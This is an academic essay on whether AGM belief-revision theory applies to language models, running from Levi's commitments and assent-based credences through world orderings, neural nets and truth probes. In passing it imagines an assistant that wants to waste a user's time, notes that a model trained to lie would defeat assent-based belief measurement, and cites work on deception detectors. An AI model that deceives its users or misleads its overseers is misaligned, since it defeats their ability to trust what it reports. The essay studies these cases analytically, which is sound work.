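A language model's failures of logical closure count against its having a belief set K only if K is supposed to list what the model actually holds. Isaac Levi instead reads K as a list of commitments, which an agent can have without any corresponding inner state. On his reading, how a system stores information has no direct bearing on whether AGM theory applies to it.

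### Commitment and performance

Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, gives the example of Jones, who believes that Bill is Joe's father and then learns that Joe is married to Sue. Jones is then committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, though he may not have worked it out. When he does work it out, his commitments stay the same, and he only comes closer to fulfilling them.

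Levi separates a commitment from the dispositions that fulfil it, such as readiness to answer "yes" when asked, and from the occasions on which the agent gives that answer. The belief set K records only the commitment. Nobody fulfils all of their commitments, because memory and computing power are limited and emotions interfere. Levi compares K to an equilibrium state in thermodynamics. The theory specifies which equilibrium should follow which, but not how the agent gets there, so it is prescriptive. Unlike Gärdenfors, Levi doubts that it explains or predicts behaviour well.

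A language model could fall short of its commitments as Jones does, but something has to make those commitments the model's own. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, likens a commitment to a promise to believe, and objects that a theory of such promises is empty unless making one helps bring about the belief. Levi expects agents who fall short to take steps to improve. It is hard to say what such a step would be for a language model, whose weights are fixed in use, unless further training by its developers counts.

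### Beliefs as explanations of behaviour

Interpretationism, a view associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, also defines belief without reference to storage. It holds that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them is the best way to explain what it does. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe a system's desires as the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs as whatever must be true for those actions to promote those goals. They quote Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire in terms of each other. On his definition, to believe p is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if p and one's other beliefs were true.

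Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to find someone to design a house extension, and it looks up Arthur Green's number. The assistant might want to help and believe that Green is an architect, or it might want to waste the user's time and believe that Green is a dentist. A single action like this fits both explanations equally well, so an interpreter has to look for beliefs and desires that fit the whole pattern of behaviour.

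*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that, on this view, an inner sentence that expresses p may be enough for belief but is not necessary. It adds that ascribing beliefs to language models can be considerably harder than ascribing them to people or animals. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) goes further and argues that researchers who search for beliefs among a model's internal representations are working at the wrong level.

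Levi and the interpretationists disagree about logical closure. An interpreter who wants to predict Jones's answers should not ascribe the belief about Sue's father-in-law while Jones would still reply "I don't know". Levi ascribes the commitment anyway. One way to combine the two views is to derive the starting sentences from behaviour and then add their logical consequences. For a language model, this requires a rule for translating its behaviour into sentences.

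### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber, Hase and colleagues propose such a rule, the Minimal Assent Connection, in *Are Language Models Rational?* It starts from the probability that a model gives to "yes" as the next token after the question "Is it the case that p?" The model minimally assents to p if this probability is sufficiently high. The rule applies to any proposition that can be phrased as a question, and it needs only the next-token probabilities that every language model computes.

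The probability of "yes" is too low to serve as a credence, or degree of belief, because a model can also agree by producing "sure" or "I couldn't agree more". Hofweber and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all such replies to get as(p), the probability of assent. They do the same for "no", "never" and other refusals to get ds(p), the probability of dissent. Some probability always goes to replies that do neither, such as "As an AI language model I cannot address issues of this nature". The definition leaves these out:

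cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here are invented figures for a model's replies to two questions about Green.

| Is it the case that Green … | Assent | Dissent | Other replies | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is an architect? | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60/0.75 = 0.80 |
| is not an architect? | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.44/0.80 = 0.55 |

The two credences add up to 1.35, which the definition deliberately allows. Hofweber and colleagues think a rational believer's assent to ¬p should match their dissent from p, but they treat this as a standard a believer can fail to meet rather than as part of the definition of credence.

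For practical use, they suggest counting only "yes" and "no", and leave the accuracy of this approximation for a given model to experiment. It can misclassify answers. "No doubt about it" begins with "no" but expresses agreement, and English speakers often answer "no" to agree with a negative question.

The proposal also locates a model's confidence in its probabilities rather than its words. Hofweber and colleagues split "I am quite sure that p" into p, which counts as assent, and a comment on the model's own state, which does not. They can then check whether the comment matches the model's credence in p. The method measures revealed belief, the belief that shows in a model's answers. It would fail for a model that had learned to lie, and they doubt that anyone can yet say what such a model believes apart from what it writes.

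### Which models should be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues classify language models that have only learned to predict text as arational, meaning that, as with a toaster, no standard of rationality applies to them. The internal states of such a model do their job if they help to predict how the training text continues. Even if the model builds a picture of the world to do this, a false picture that predicted the text better would be an improvement. The text also contradicts itself in many places, unlike the world that humans learn from, so requiring the model to be coherent would work against its purpose.

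Later training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states acquire a second function, being true, which inconsistent states cannot all fulfill. Hofweber and colleagues think that linking a camera to the model could have the same effect, as could training it on text chosen for its truth, but not on text that merely happened to be true. They concede that raters reward what the raters themselves believe to be true, which may not be close enough to the truth.

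For credences they rely on a theorem that James Joyce proved in 1998. Each credence's score is its squared distance from 1 if the sentence is true, or from 0 if it is false, and a lower total is better. Credences of 0.80 that Green is an architect and 0.55 that he is not have a total score of 0.3425 if he is an architect and 0.8425 if he is not. Credences of 0.625 and 0.375, which add up to 1, score about 0.281 and 0.781, which is better in both cases. Joyce showed that for every set of credences that breaks the laws of probability, another set that follows them scores better whatever the facts are, so a system that aims at truth has a reason to obey those laws.

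The argument supports only part of AGM theory. Aiming at truth is a reason to avoid contradictions, but a believer who overlooks a consequence of true beliefs has not believed anything false. The function of truthfulness therefore supports consistency, while closure still depends on Levi's notion of commitment. Neither truthfulness nor commitment supports the postulates that tie K\*p to the old beliefs and the new input. Hofweber and colleagues say that norms for changing beliefs do not yet apply to language models, because nothing clearly counts as evidence for a model and an edit to its weights is done to it from outside. Only the state that results from the edit ought to be coherent.

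Goldstein and Levinstein see more room for revision. They discuss Grace Helton's argument that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong counter-evidence, which seems to exclude a system with frozen weights. They reply that models adapt to information in the prompt. If that counts as responding to evidence, norms of revision could apply within a conversation even though they do not apply to model editing.

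When a tuned model contradicts itself, researchers cannot tell from its answers alone whether it is incoherent or faithfully imitating inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that distinguishing the two requires models trained on text whose consistency the experimenter controls.

### One contradiction puts every sentence in K

Hofweber and colleagues stop at credences, but AGM theory needs a set of sentences. The obvious step is to choose a threshold t, let A be the set of all sentences whose credence is at least t, and define

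K = Cn(A)

With a threshold of 0.5, both "Green is an architect" and "Green is not an architect" are in A. Let r be any sentence, such as "the Moon is made of cheese". The first sentence implies "Green is an architect or r", which together with the second implies r. So these two answers are enough to put every sentence in the language into K.

A model that is reliable about everything except Green now has the same K as one that affirms nonsense on every subject, and nothing in K could guide a repair. Gärdenfors called this "epistemic hell". According to Olsson, Levi long had no account of how an agent could reason its way out, since the reasoning would have to start from beliefs that rule nothing in or out. Olsson says Levi later held that the agent must escape by routine rather than deliberation.

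Checking each sentence against its negation would not catch every inconsistency. A model might assent to "Green studied at the architecture school", "if he studied there, he is an architect" and "he is not an architect". These three sentences are inconsistent together, although any two of them are consistent.

People contradict themselves too, and the same construction would commit anyone who did so to everything, which suggests that the construction is at fault. An interpretationist would not build K this way. If a model writes about Green as an architect in every other context, the best explanation of a stray "yes" to the negative question is that it was a slip. The Minimal Assent Connection cannot allow for slips because it treats each question separately.

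### Raising the threshold

A threshold of 0.9 keeps both sentences about Green out of A. If a model's credences obey the laws of probability, any threshold above 0.5 prevents A from containing two sentences that contradict each other, but closure under logical consequence still causes problems.

Suppose a model has twenty independent beliefs, each with a credence of 0.95. All of them pass the threshold, so K contains their conjunction. But the probability that all twenty are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so K commits the model to a sentence that, by its own credences, is more likely false than true. With 45 such beliefs, the sentence "at least one of these is false" has a credence of just over 0.90. It enters A as well, and K again contains every sentence, even though the model has made no mistake.

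The beliefs need not be independent. In a lottery with twenty tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.95 probability of losing, yet they cannot all lose. This is the lottery paradox, and it arises for any threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough.

Levi argues that even a probability of 1 is not enough for full belief. If someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, the probability that the game ends is 1, but it might go on forever. Someone who fully believes a claim no longer treats its falsehood as a serious possibility, and we cannot tell from probability alone whether they do. A threshold of 1 would be useless for language models in any case. Softmax, the standard function for turning a model's final outputs into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero, including "no", so no credence reaches 1 and the belief set K shrinks to the tautologies.

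### Three repairs

One repair is to remove enough of A to make it consistent before closing it under logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this consolidation and explains that it works for belief bases but not for belief sets, because inconsistent bases can still differ from one another. As in the 1985 construction of contraction, a selection function chooses among subsets, in this case the largest consistent subsets of A. Twenty unrelated contradictory pairs produce 2²⁰ such subsets, more than a million, and testing a large set of sentences for consistency is computationally hard. The selection also needs a preference among beliefs, which the entrenchment ordering was supposed to provide.

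Assent also does not separate basic beliefs from derived ones. Suppose a model assents to "Green is an architect", to "Green is not an architect" and, because of the first, to "Green is an architect or a dentist". One of the two largest consistent subsets drops the first sentence and keeps the other two, which together imply that Green is a dentist. Yet the model accepted the "or" sentence only because of the first, which this subset omits. Belief bases avoid this by leaving out mere consequences, but a model assents to both basic and derived beliefs.

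Restricting K to one topic is another way to limit the damage from a contradiction. If K covers only European capitals, a contradiction about Green's job does not affect it. The restriction also prevents inferences that cross topics. "Green lives in Rome" and "Rome is in Italy" imply that Green lives in Italy, but if one sentence belongs to biography and the other to geography, no single K contains both. Someone must also draw the boundaries, and a topic may contain contradictions of its own. Levi would object to having several sets at all because, as Olsson reports, he holds that an agent should have one standard of what is seriously possible and use it for every purpose.

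The remaining option is to weaken the logic. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply everything. The argument about the Moon must then have an invalid step, and in many of these logics it is the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B. A model could then have contradictory commitments about Green without being committed to the Moon being made of cheese. But it would lose an inference that people use constantly, and AGM's proofs, which assume at least classical logic, would have to be redone. There would also be less reason to revise, since contradictions would do less harm. Olsson mentions an argument by Otávio Bueno that Levi's own theory would be better if it allowed inconsistency.

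Paraconsistency doesn't solve the problem with the twenty beliefs at 0.95, which comes from combining premises. A logic can avoid that problem by drawing consequences from only one sentence at a time. If the credences are coherent, whatever follows from a single sentence is at least as probable as that sentence, so everything in K stays above the threshold. But then "Green studied at the school" and "if he studied there, he is an architect" no longer yield "Green is an architect" unless the model also assents to the two premises joined by "and".

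### One set of commitments or many

Each of these repairs starts from A, but strictly there is a separate A for each context, because A depends on more than the question. A chatbot's prompt also contains its developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and changing either of these, or rewording the question, can change the answer. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a model as a simulator of writers, which would account for the effect of context.

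When a model's answers differ between personas, such as an encyclopedia in one conversation and Green's misinformed neighbour in another, it is reasonable to treat each persona as a separate believer with its own belief set K. But a second believer is not a plausible explanation when the same persona affirms "Green is an architect" but not "Green works as an architect". Either that persona's commitments are unsettled on the point, or it is violating them.

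Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend the view that beliefs belong to the character in a conversation. They use Dennett's test, by which a mental state is real if the most efficient accurate description of what happens has to mention it. The beliefs of Dungeons & Dragons characters fail this test because the players' own beliefs and desires explain the game at least as well. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot has no such player behind it. Several copies of a model, or several different models, may produce the replies in one conversation, and outside dialogues a tuned model behaves much like one that has only learned to predict text. They leave open whether Dennett's test is the right one.

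Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, reaches a similar conclusion about what he calls quasi-beliefs, a term that leaves open whether the beliefs are genuine. In his view, they belong to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. On both accounts, the belief set K belongs to a conversation, and a user's correction is an input to that K. But most of what a chatbot affirms about Paris is the same in every conversation, and only their shared weights explain why these belief sets agree.

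Levi's theory offers a way to recover a single belief set. When two agents disagree, Levi takes their common ground to be the sentences in both belief sets, which themselves form a belief set. If the encyclopedia persona is committed to "Green is an architect" and the neighbour to "Green is a teacher", both are committed to "Green is an architect or a teacher", even if neither would ever produce that sentence. The common ground is consistent as long as one of the sets is. However, it shrinks as personas are added, and if a model can play a flat-earther, a liar and a medieval monk, its personas may share little beyond tautologies. Keeping only the default assistant persona avoids this but requires deciding in advance whose commitments count. Editing the weights can change the belief sets of all the personas at once, and AGM theory, whose operations take one K and one sentence, has no rule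 for how those changes should be related.

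## AGM through orderings of possible worlds

A belief set K built from the sentences a model affirms depends on how the questions are worded, and a single contradiction among them puts every sentence into K. An equivalent version of AGM theory starts with a set of possible worlds ranked by plausibility. It treats sentences only as a convenient way to pick out sets of worlds, so a system that stores no sentences might still revise its beliefs as the theory requires.

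### Revision as a choice of worlds

Let φ stand for any sentence and [φ] for the set of worlds in which φ is true. [K] is the set of worlds in which every sentence in the agent's belief set K is true. The more the agent believes, the fewer worlds [K] contains. If the agent believes only tautologies, [K] contains every world, and if the agent's beliefs are inconsistent, [K] is empty.

Any set of worlds determines a belief set, which consists of the sentences true in all of them. Whatever follows from sentences true in a world is also true in that world, so the belief set contains its own logical consequences, as Closure requires. Logically equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds, so revising by either one gives the same result, as Extensionality requires. Both properties are hard for language models to satisfy.

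Revision also needs a plausibility ordering, ≤K, which compares every pair of worlds and puts the worlds in [K] first. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved in 1991, for languages with finitely many basic sentences, that a revision operation satisfies all eight AGM postulates if and only if each K has such an ordering for which

[K\*φ] = min([φ], ≤K)

Here "min" picks out the most plausible worlds in a set. To revise by φ, the agent moves to the most plausible worlds in which φ is true. Adam Grove had proved a closely related theorem in 1988. Contraction has a matching formula:

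[K÷φ] = [K] ∪ min([¬φ], ≤K)

An agent who gives up φ keeps every world they allowed before and readmits the most plausible worlds in which φ is false.

Arthur Green's case involves two facts, whether he studied at the architecture school (p) and whether he is an architect (q), so four worlds are enough to represent it. The agent believes both p and q, so [K] contains only the world in which both are true. To give up q, the agent adds to [K] the more plausible of the two worlds in which Green is not an architect, or both if they are equally plausible.

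| Most plausible world without q | Worlds in [K÷q] | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Both false | Both true; both false | p→q stays, p goes |
| Only p true | Both true; only p true | p stays, p→q goes |
| The two are level | All except "only q true" | Both go |

These are the three outcomes that the entrenchment ordering produced, and the two orderings carry the same information. A sentence is more entrenched when the worlds in which it is false are less plausible. For example, p→q is false only in the world where Green studied at the school and is not an architect, so an agent who finds that world implausible keeps the conditional. The converse, q→p, survives every time because it is false only in the world where Green is an architect who did not study at the school, and giving up q adds only worlds in which q is false.

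The theorem does not specify where the ordering comes from. Aravanis describes a method that Mukesh Dalal proposed in 1988, which ranks each world by how many basic sentences have a different truth value there than in the nearest world in [K]. This ranking depends on the choice of basic sentences. If they are p and q, the world "only p true" is one step from [K] and the world "both false" is two steps away, so an agent who gives up q keeps p. If we describe the same four worlds with q and "Green is an architect if and only if he studied at the school" as the basic sentences, "both false" is one step away and "only p true" is two, so the agent gives up p as well.

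### How little logic the theorem needs

In *General Belief Revision*, Delgrande, Peppas and Woltran ask what a logic must contain for AGM revision to be possible. Their framework has a language, a finite set of at least two worlds, and a function that assigns to each sentence the worlds in which it is true. For any two worlds, some sentence must be true in the first and not in the second. These are the only requirements, so the sentences need no internal structure and the language need not contain "and", "or" or "not".

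Some sets of worlds cannot be described in a weak language. Horn logic, a restricted logic common in computing, has no sentence equivalent to "p or q". The most plausible worlds compatible with an input might then form a set that no belief set describes, so Delgrande and colleagues exclude orderings that lead to this. They also add a postulate against cycles, such as one world being more plausible than a second, the second more plausible than a third, and the third more plausible than the first. Without this postulate, a revision operation in Horn logic can meet all eight AGM postulates and still produce such a cycle. Both additions are redundant in classical propositional logic. With them, the match between postulates and orderings holds even for a language whose sentences only list basic facts and their negations.

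The theory can be applied to a language model without first translating English into logical formulas, but it requires a function that gives the worlds in which each sentence is true. Delgrande and colleagues say that their approach is inapplicable to a system without such a function. In weak languages, the Levi identity also cannot always define revision in terms of contraction, because it uses ¬φ as well as φ, and a language may contain φ without its negation.

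### Revising more than once

The eight postulates govern a single change and don't specify how the agent ranks the worlds afterwards, so an agent could satisfy them every time and still behave erratically over a series of revisions. In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four conditions that link the ordering before a revision by φ to the ordering after it.

| Two worlds, w and v | After revising by φ |
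|---|---|
| φ is true in both | Their order is unchanged. |
| φ is false in both | Their order is unchanged. |
| φ is true in w only, and w was more plausible | w is still more plausible. |
| φ is true in w only, and w was at least as plausible | w is still at least as plausible. |

Learning φ may raise worlds where φ is true above worlds where it is false, but never the reverse. The agent chooses how far they rise. Suppose an agent ranks Green's worlds in the order "both true", "both false", "only p true", "only q true", then learns that Green is not an architect, and later that he did study at the school.

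Under lexicographic revision, the news about his job puts every world in which q is false ahead of every world in which q is true. If the agent then learns p, it moves to "only p true" and concludes that Green studied at the school without becoming an architect. A more cautious policy moves only the best world in which q is false, "both false", to the front and leaves the others in their old order. An agent following this policy moves to "both true" when it learns p, and so believes again that Green is an architect, although nobody has withdrawn the correction. Both policies satisfy all four conditions.

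The conditions rule out full-meet revision, the AGM operation that keeps only the new sentence and its consequences when that sentence contradicts the existing beliefs. Full-meet revision ranks all worlds outside the new [K] as equally plausible, which erases distinctions that the new information gave no reason to erase.

Two agents with the same K can therefore differ in what they believe after two revisions. Darwiche and Pearl apply revision to an agent's epistemic state, which includes the ordering as well as the beliefs. Similarly, two neural networks may give identical answers to every question and still have different weights, so the same training step can change their answers differently.

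### Inference by settling

Gärdenfors himself looked for this kind of structure in neural networks. Balkenius and Gärdenfors (1991), in *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks*, describe the state of a network as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each neuron's activity, and call such a list a schema. A network represents a schema when every neuron is at least as active as the schema specifies, so more activity means more information. Taking the higher number for each neuron combines two schemata, and taking the lower number gives what they have in common.

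In nonmonotonic inference, an added premise can remove a conclusion. This is closely related to revision, because for a fixed K one can read "φ normally implies ψ" as "ψ is in K\*φ". Balkenius and Gärdenfors study networks in which activity spreads along the connections until it stops changing. Part of the input may fade along the way, so they clamp it, keeping every neuron at or above the level the input gave it. One schema then implies another if the stable state reached from the first contains the second.

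Their simplest example has four neurons. Neuron 2 excites neuron 3, and neuron 4 inhibits neuron 3 more strongly. When the input activates neurons 1 and 2, neuron 3 turns on, so the network infers the schema made up of neurons 2 and 3. When the input also activates neuron 4, neuron 3 stays off and the network no longer infers that schema. The exception results from the relative strengths of two connections, with no explicit rule for it.

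Several postulates for this kind of inference hold trivially. For example, every schema implies itself, and a schema that implies each of two others implies their combination. Reciprocity is more demanding, since it requires that schemata that imply each other also imply all the same things. Any plausibility ordering of worlds guarantees this, because if the best φ-worlds all make ψ true and the best ψ-worlds all make φ true, the two sets of worlds are the same.

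Balkenius and Gärdenfors give a counterexample, again with four neurons. All the connections work equally in both directions.

| Neurons | Strength of connection |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +1 |
| 1 and 4 | +2 |
| 3 and 4 | +3 |
| 2 and 3 | −10 |

An input to neuron 1 activates neurons 2 and 4. Neuron 4 then excites neuron 3, but neuron 2 is already inhibiting neuron 3. An input to neuron 4 activates neurons 1 and 3, and neuron 3 keeps neuron 2 inactive. Neurons 1 and 4 therefore imply each other, but neuron 1 implies neuron 2 while neuron 4 implies neuron 3. The outcome depends on which neuron becomes active first, and no ranking of worlds could reproduce it.

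The problem disappeared when Balkenius and Gärdenfors used shunting, a rule modelled on biological neurons. Under this rule, one input can never completely block the effect of another of the opposite sign. With the same connections, inputs to neuron 1 and to neuron 4 now led to the same stable state. Extensive simulations suggested that all shunting networks satisfy Reciprocity, but Balkenius and Gärdenfors did not prove it.

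Distribution, which AGM revision also guarantees, does not always hold either. It requires that whatever follows from each of two schemata also follows from their disjunction ("one or the other"). Suppose that neurons 1 and 3 each excite neuron 4, and that neuron 2 inhibits it more weakly. Neurons 1 and 2 together activate neuron 4, and so do neurons 2 and 3. But Balkenius and Gärdenfors define the disjunction of two schemata as their overlap, which here is neuron 2 alone, and neuron 2 only inhibits neuron 4. Overlap is a poor substitute for "or" because the features that cats and dogs share do not amount to the claim that something is a cat or a dog.

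### Energy as a plausibility ordering

In *Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks*, Pinkas (1991) also defined reasoning by a ranking of worlds, independently of any symbolic language. He showed how to treat every network with symmetric connections as searching for a world that satisfies the knowledge in its weights.

In 2004 Blutner, in *Nonmonotonic Inferences and Neural Networks*, used a ranking by energy, a quantity that physicists had applied to magnetic materials. Each node has an activity s between −1 and 1, with 0 for no information. The energy of a state is

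E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between nodes i and j and the sum runs over all pairs of nodes. Energy is low when nodes with a positive connection agree and nodes with a negative connection disagree. A Boltzmann machine, a network that adds gradually decreasing random noise to its updates, settles into the lowest-energy states that contain the input. This rule has the same form as min([φ], ≤K), with complete states as worlds and energy as the ordering.

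In Blutner's example, the weight is 0.2 between nodes 1 and 2, 0.1 between nodes 1 and 3, and −1 between nodes 2 and 3. If the input fixes node 1 at 1, four complete states are possible.

| Node 2 | Node 3 | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| −1 | −1 | 1.3 |

The network therefore infers that node 2 is on and node 3 is off. Blutner proves that this kind of inference satisfies Cut and Cautious Monotonicity, which together are equivalent to Reciprocity.

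Energy also explains the earlier counterexample. With activities of 0 and 1, the state with neurons 1, 2 and 4 on has energy −3, and the state with neurons 1, 3 and 4 on has energy −5. Starting from neuron 1, the network gets stuck in the higher-energy state. A Boltzmann machine would find the lower-energy state from either starting point.

Weights can therefore determine a plausibility ordering without storing any sentences. In Blutner's network, three weights rank all eight complete states, and changing any one weight alters the energy of every state. But Blutner's translation into logic assumes local coding, in which each node stands for one basic sentence. In a distributed network, a complete state of the nodes need not correspond to any complete description of the world.

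Leitgeb's *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II* uses distributed coding. Each node in an inhibition net is either active or inactive, and some connections block others. A sentence counts as believed when a particular set of nodes is active. In one example, node 1 stands for "bird", nodes 1 and 2 for "can fly", nodes 1 and 3 for "has wings", and nodes 1 and 4 for "penguin". Node 1 activates nodes 2 and 3, but node 4 blocks the connection from node 1 to node 2. The net infers from "bird" alone that the animal can fly and has wings. It infers from "bird" and "penguin" together that the animal has wings but cannot fly.

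Leitgeb proved that five standard systems of logic each match a class of these nets, whereas Balkenius and Gärdenfors had stated no formal results about such inferences. Every net in the class obeys the system's rules, and for every set of inferences that obeys the rules, some net in the class draws exactly those inferences. One of the systems, P, includes Distribution, though only for nets that meet extra conditions. Even P allows orderings that leave some worlds unranked against each other, while AGM theory requires a complete ranking. Leitgeb also stipulates which nodes stand for which sentence, but an observer of a language model would have to discover this.

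The weights in the 1991 model and the connections in Leitgeb's nets are fixed, so the underlying K and its ordering never change. Settling computes what K\*φ would be, which resembles a language model's response to a prompt more than an edit to its weights. In *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*, Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2024) extend this approach to learning. They repeatedly apply Hebb's rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, until the network stops changing. They describe the effect as a kind of plausibility upgrade, so learning itself changes the ordering. Language models instead learn by reducing prediction errors.

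### Training as a series of belief sets

Aravanis's networks have inputs and outputs of 0 or 1, and they also learn by reducing errors. Each input corresponds to a basic sentence, so each combination of input values is a world. If a network has a single output, [K] is the set of worlds for which that output is 1. Changing the weights changes K whenever it changes the output for at least one world.

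In one experiment, a network with three inputs, a, b and c, and a hidden layer of 100 units learned to output 1 when at least two of the inputs were 1. Its outputs passed through four stages.

| Stage | Worlds in [K] | K is equivalent to | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | A tautology | 50% |
| 2 | 7 | a∨b∨c | 62.5% |
| 3 | 6 | a∨b | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | At least two of a, b and c | 100% |

Every step in this example removes worlds and adds none, so in AGM terms each one is only an expansion. The example never requires choosing which beliefs to give up, which is the difficult part of the theory.

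For the general case, Aravanis first proved that every change of K during training is a full-meet revision by one sentence followed by a full-meet contraction by another. A newer theorem replaces the full-meet operations with lexicographic revision and a similar form of contraction, which satisfy Darwiche and Pearl's conditions and their counterparts for contraction. The theorem assumes that if an earlier and a later stage agree on an input, every stage between them also agrees. A network that learns the right answer to an input, loses it and learns it again violates this assumption. Aravanis says the assumption often holds in practice but is not guaranteed.

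Another experiment used 30 images of handwritten zeros and ones, each reduced to 10 by 10 black-and-white pixels. Over five stages the network's accuracy rose from 43 to 97 per cent (29 of the 30 images). Aravanis reports that the assumption held here too, but K depends on all 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, about 10³⁰, so a full check would have to cover them all. At the original resolution of 28 by 28 pixels, black-and-white images would give 2⁷⁸⁴ worlds, or about 10²³⁶.

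A more basic problem is that [K] in AGM theory contains the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs, whereas in Aravanis's model it contains the inputs that fall under a concept. The trained network in the first experiment classifies each input by whether at least two of its values are 1. It does not believe that at least two are 1, and it correctly outputs 0 when all of them are 0. A network that has correctly learned to output 0 for every input has an empty [K], so its K contains every sentence. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 would give the same network a K that contains only tautologies.

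The theorems also explain little about what drives training. In Aravanis's five-world example, [K] changes from world 1 to worlds 4 and 5, and then to worlds 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first change is a revision by a sentence true in exactly worlds 4 and 5, and the second is a contraction that readmits worlds 2 and 3. Writing these sentences requires knowing the outcome of each step. With full-meet operations, suitable sentences exist for any two belief sets, so even a training step that ruined the network would have an AGM description.

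Aravanis replies that the sentences are not arbitrary, because the training labels drive the changes and so the sentences carry information from those labels. That seems right, but it makes the sentences a record of what training did. The optimization algorithm computes the next weights from the error, without using a plausibility ordering.

Belief-change operations can instead determine how a classifier changes. Aravanis cites work by Coste-Marquis and Marquis and by Schwind and colleagues on adding background knowledge to Boolean classifiers, which give yes-or-no answers to yes-or-no inputs. They found limitations in the traditional operations and proposed editing operations that change the classifier as little as possible. Schwind and colleagues later built a learning method from gradual, noise-tolerant belief changes that was competitive with standard machine learning on binary classification.

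### What would count as a world for a transformer

Treating inputs as worlds does not work well for a transformer. Each prompt would be a world, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, which is too many to manage. Most prompts also do not specify how things are. For example, the question "What does Arthur Green do for a living?" is compatible with all four of his worlds.

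Stable states are no easier to find in a transformer, because activity passes through its layers once, in one direction, for each new token. Balkenius and Gärdenfors, and Blutner, use guarantees that a network will settle into a stable state, but these require connections that are equally strong in both directions, which a transformer does not have. A transformer also does not clamp the prompt, so it may produce text that contradicts it.

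A more promising approach is to describe each world in words and rank the descriptions by the probability the model gives them. Suppose the relative probabilities for Green are 0.50 for "both true", 0.30 for "both false", 0.15 for "only p true" and 0.05 for "only q true". Revising by ¬q then leads to "both false", the most probable description in which q is false. By Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem, revisions based on this ranking satisfy every AGM postulate, but so would revisions based on any other numbers. The observer performs the revision by consulting the ranking, so only an experiment can show whether the model itself would deny that Green studied at the school once a user tells it that he is not an architect.

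Each world can be described in many ways, and the ranking may also change with the wording. Exact ties between probabilities are rare, so [K] would usually contain a single world, and the model would count as believing or disbelieving every sentence. To avoid this, the observer would have to treat similar probabilities as equal and choose how similar they must be. Covering every combination of thirty yes-or-no facts takes more than a billion descriptions. The observer must also choose those facts, and so still needs sentences to specify which worlds the model is ranking.

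## Reading a belief set from a model's activations

Questioning a model and having it rank descriptions of possible worlds both give results that depend on wording. The alternative is to look for the belief set K in the model's activations. If the activations contain a signal that tracks what the model treats as true, a decoder for that signal could recover K even though no weight stores a sentence. Such a decoder would also rebut the sceptics' argument, which holds only if there is no stable, principled way to decode a network into sentences.

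### From concepts to propositions

Chalmers calls this project propositional interpretability. It explains an AI system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside, whereas much other work identifies only which concepts are active. Knowing the active concepts is not enough to tell which proposition the system represents, as in the earlier example of the features for "Green" and "architect". The attitude also matters, because a system that represents some group as often failing to get loans might believe this or have it as a goal.

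Chalmers's long-term challenge is thought logging, which means building a second program that takes the facts about a system's computation and lists the system's beliefs, goals and credences as they change. The beliefs in such a log would be a running record of the belief set K. A complete log may be impossible because the list of beliefs, like K, may be infinite. One solution is a log that answers queries instead of listing everything. For K, this is a membership test, which takes any sentence and determines whether it is in the set.

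Chalmers locates lasting beliefs in a network's weights. An observer who wants to read one from activations therefore has to make it active first, usually by giving the model a sentence that expresses it.

The philosopher David Lewis posed a similar problem in 1974: given all the physical facts about a man called Karl, work out what he believes, wants and means. Nobody has all those facts about a person, but researchers can record every weight and activation of a model they run themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) argues that this access makes up for the failure of the usual tests. An economist can test whether someone thinks P is more likely than Q by offering them a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. This test fails for a language model because it cannot collect its winnings, and it is unclear whether it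 would care about money.

### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, a researcher collects statements whose truth value is known, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and labels each one true or false. The model processes the statements one at a time, and the researcher records its activations at a chosen layer, often for the last token. These activations are a list of numbers, which is the probe's only input. A linear probe multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts the coefficients to fit the labels and does not change the model's weights.

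Suppose each activation pattern had two numbers, with an average of (2, 1) for true statements and (0, −1) for false ones. A simple method takes the difference between these averages, (2, 2), as the direction of truth and puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. The score of a pattern (x, y) is then 2x + 2y − 2. A new statement with the pattern (1.5, 0.5) scores 2, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−score) turns into a probability of about 0.88.

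The researcher then tests the probe on statements left out of its training. This test is essential because real patterns have thousands of numbers. With 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can generally fit any labelling of up to 4,097 statements, even a random one.

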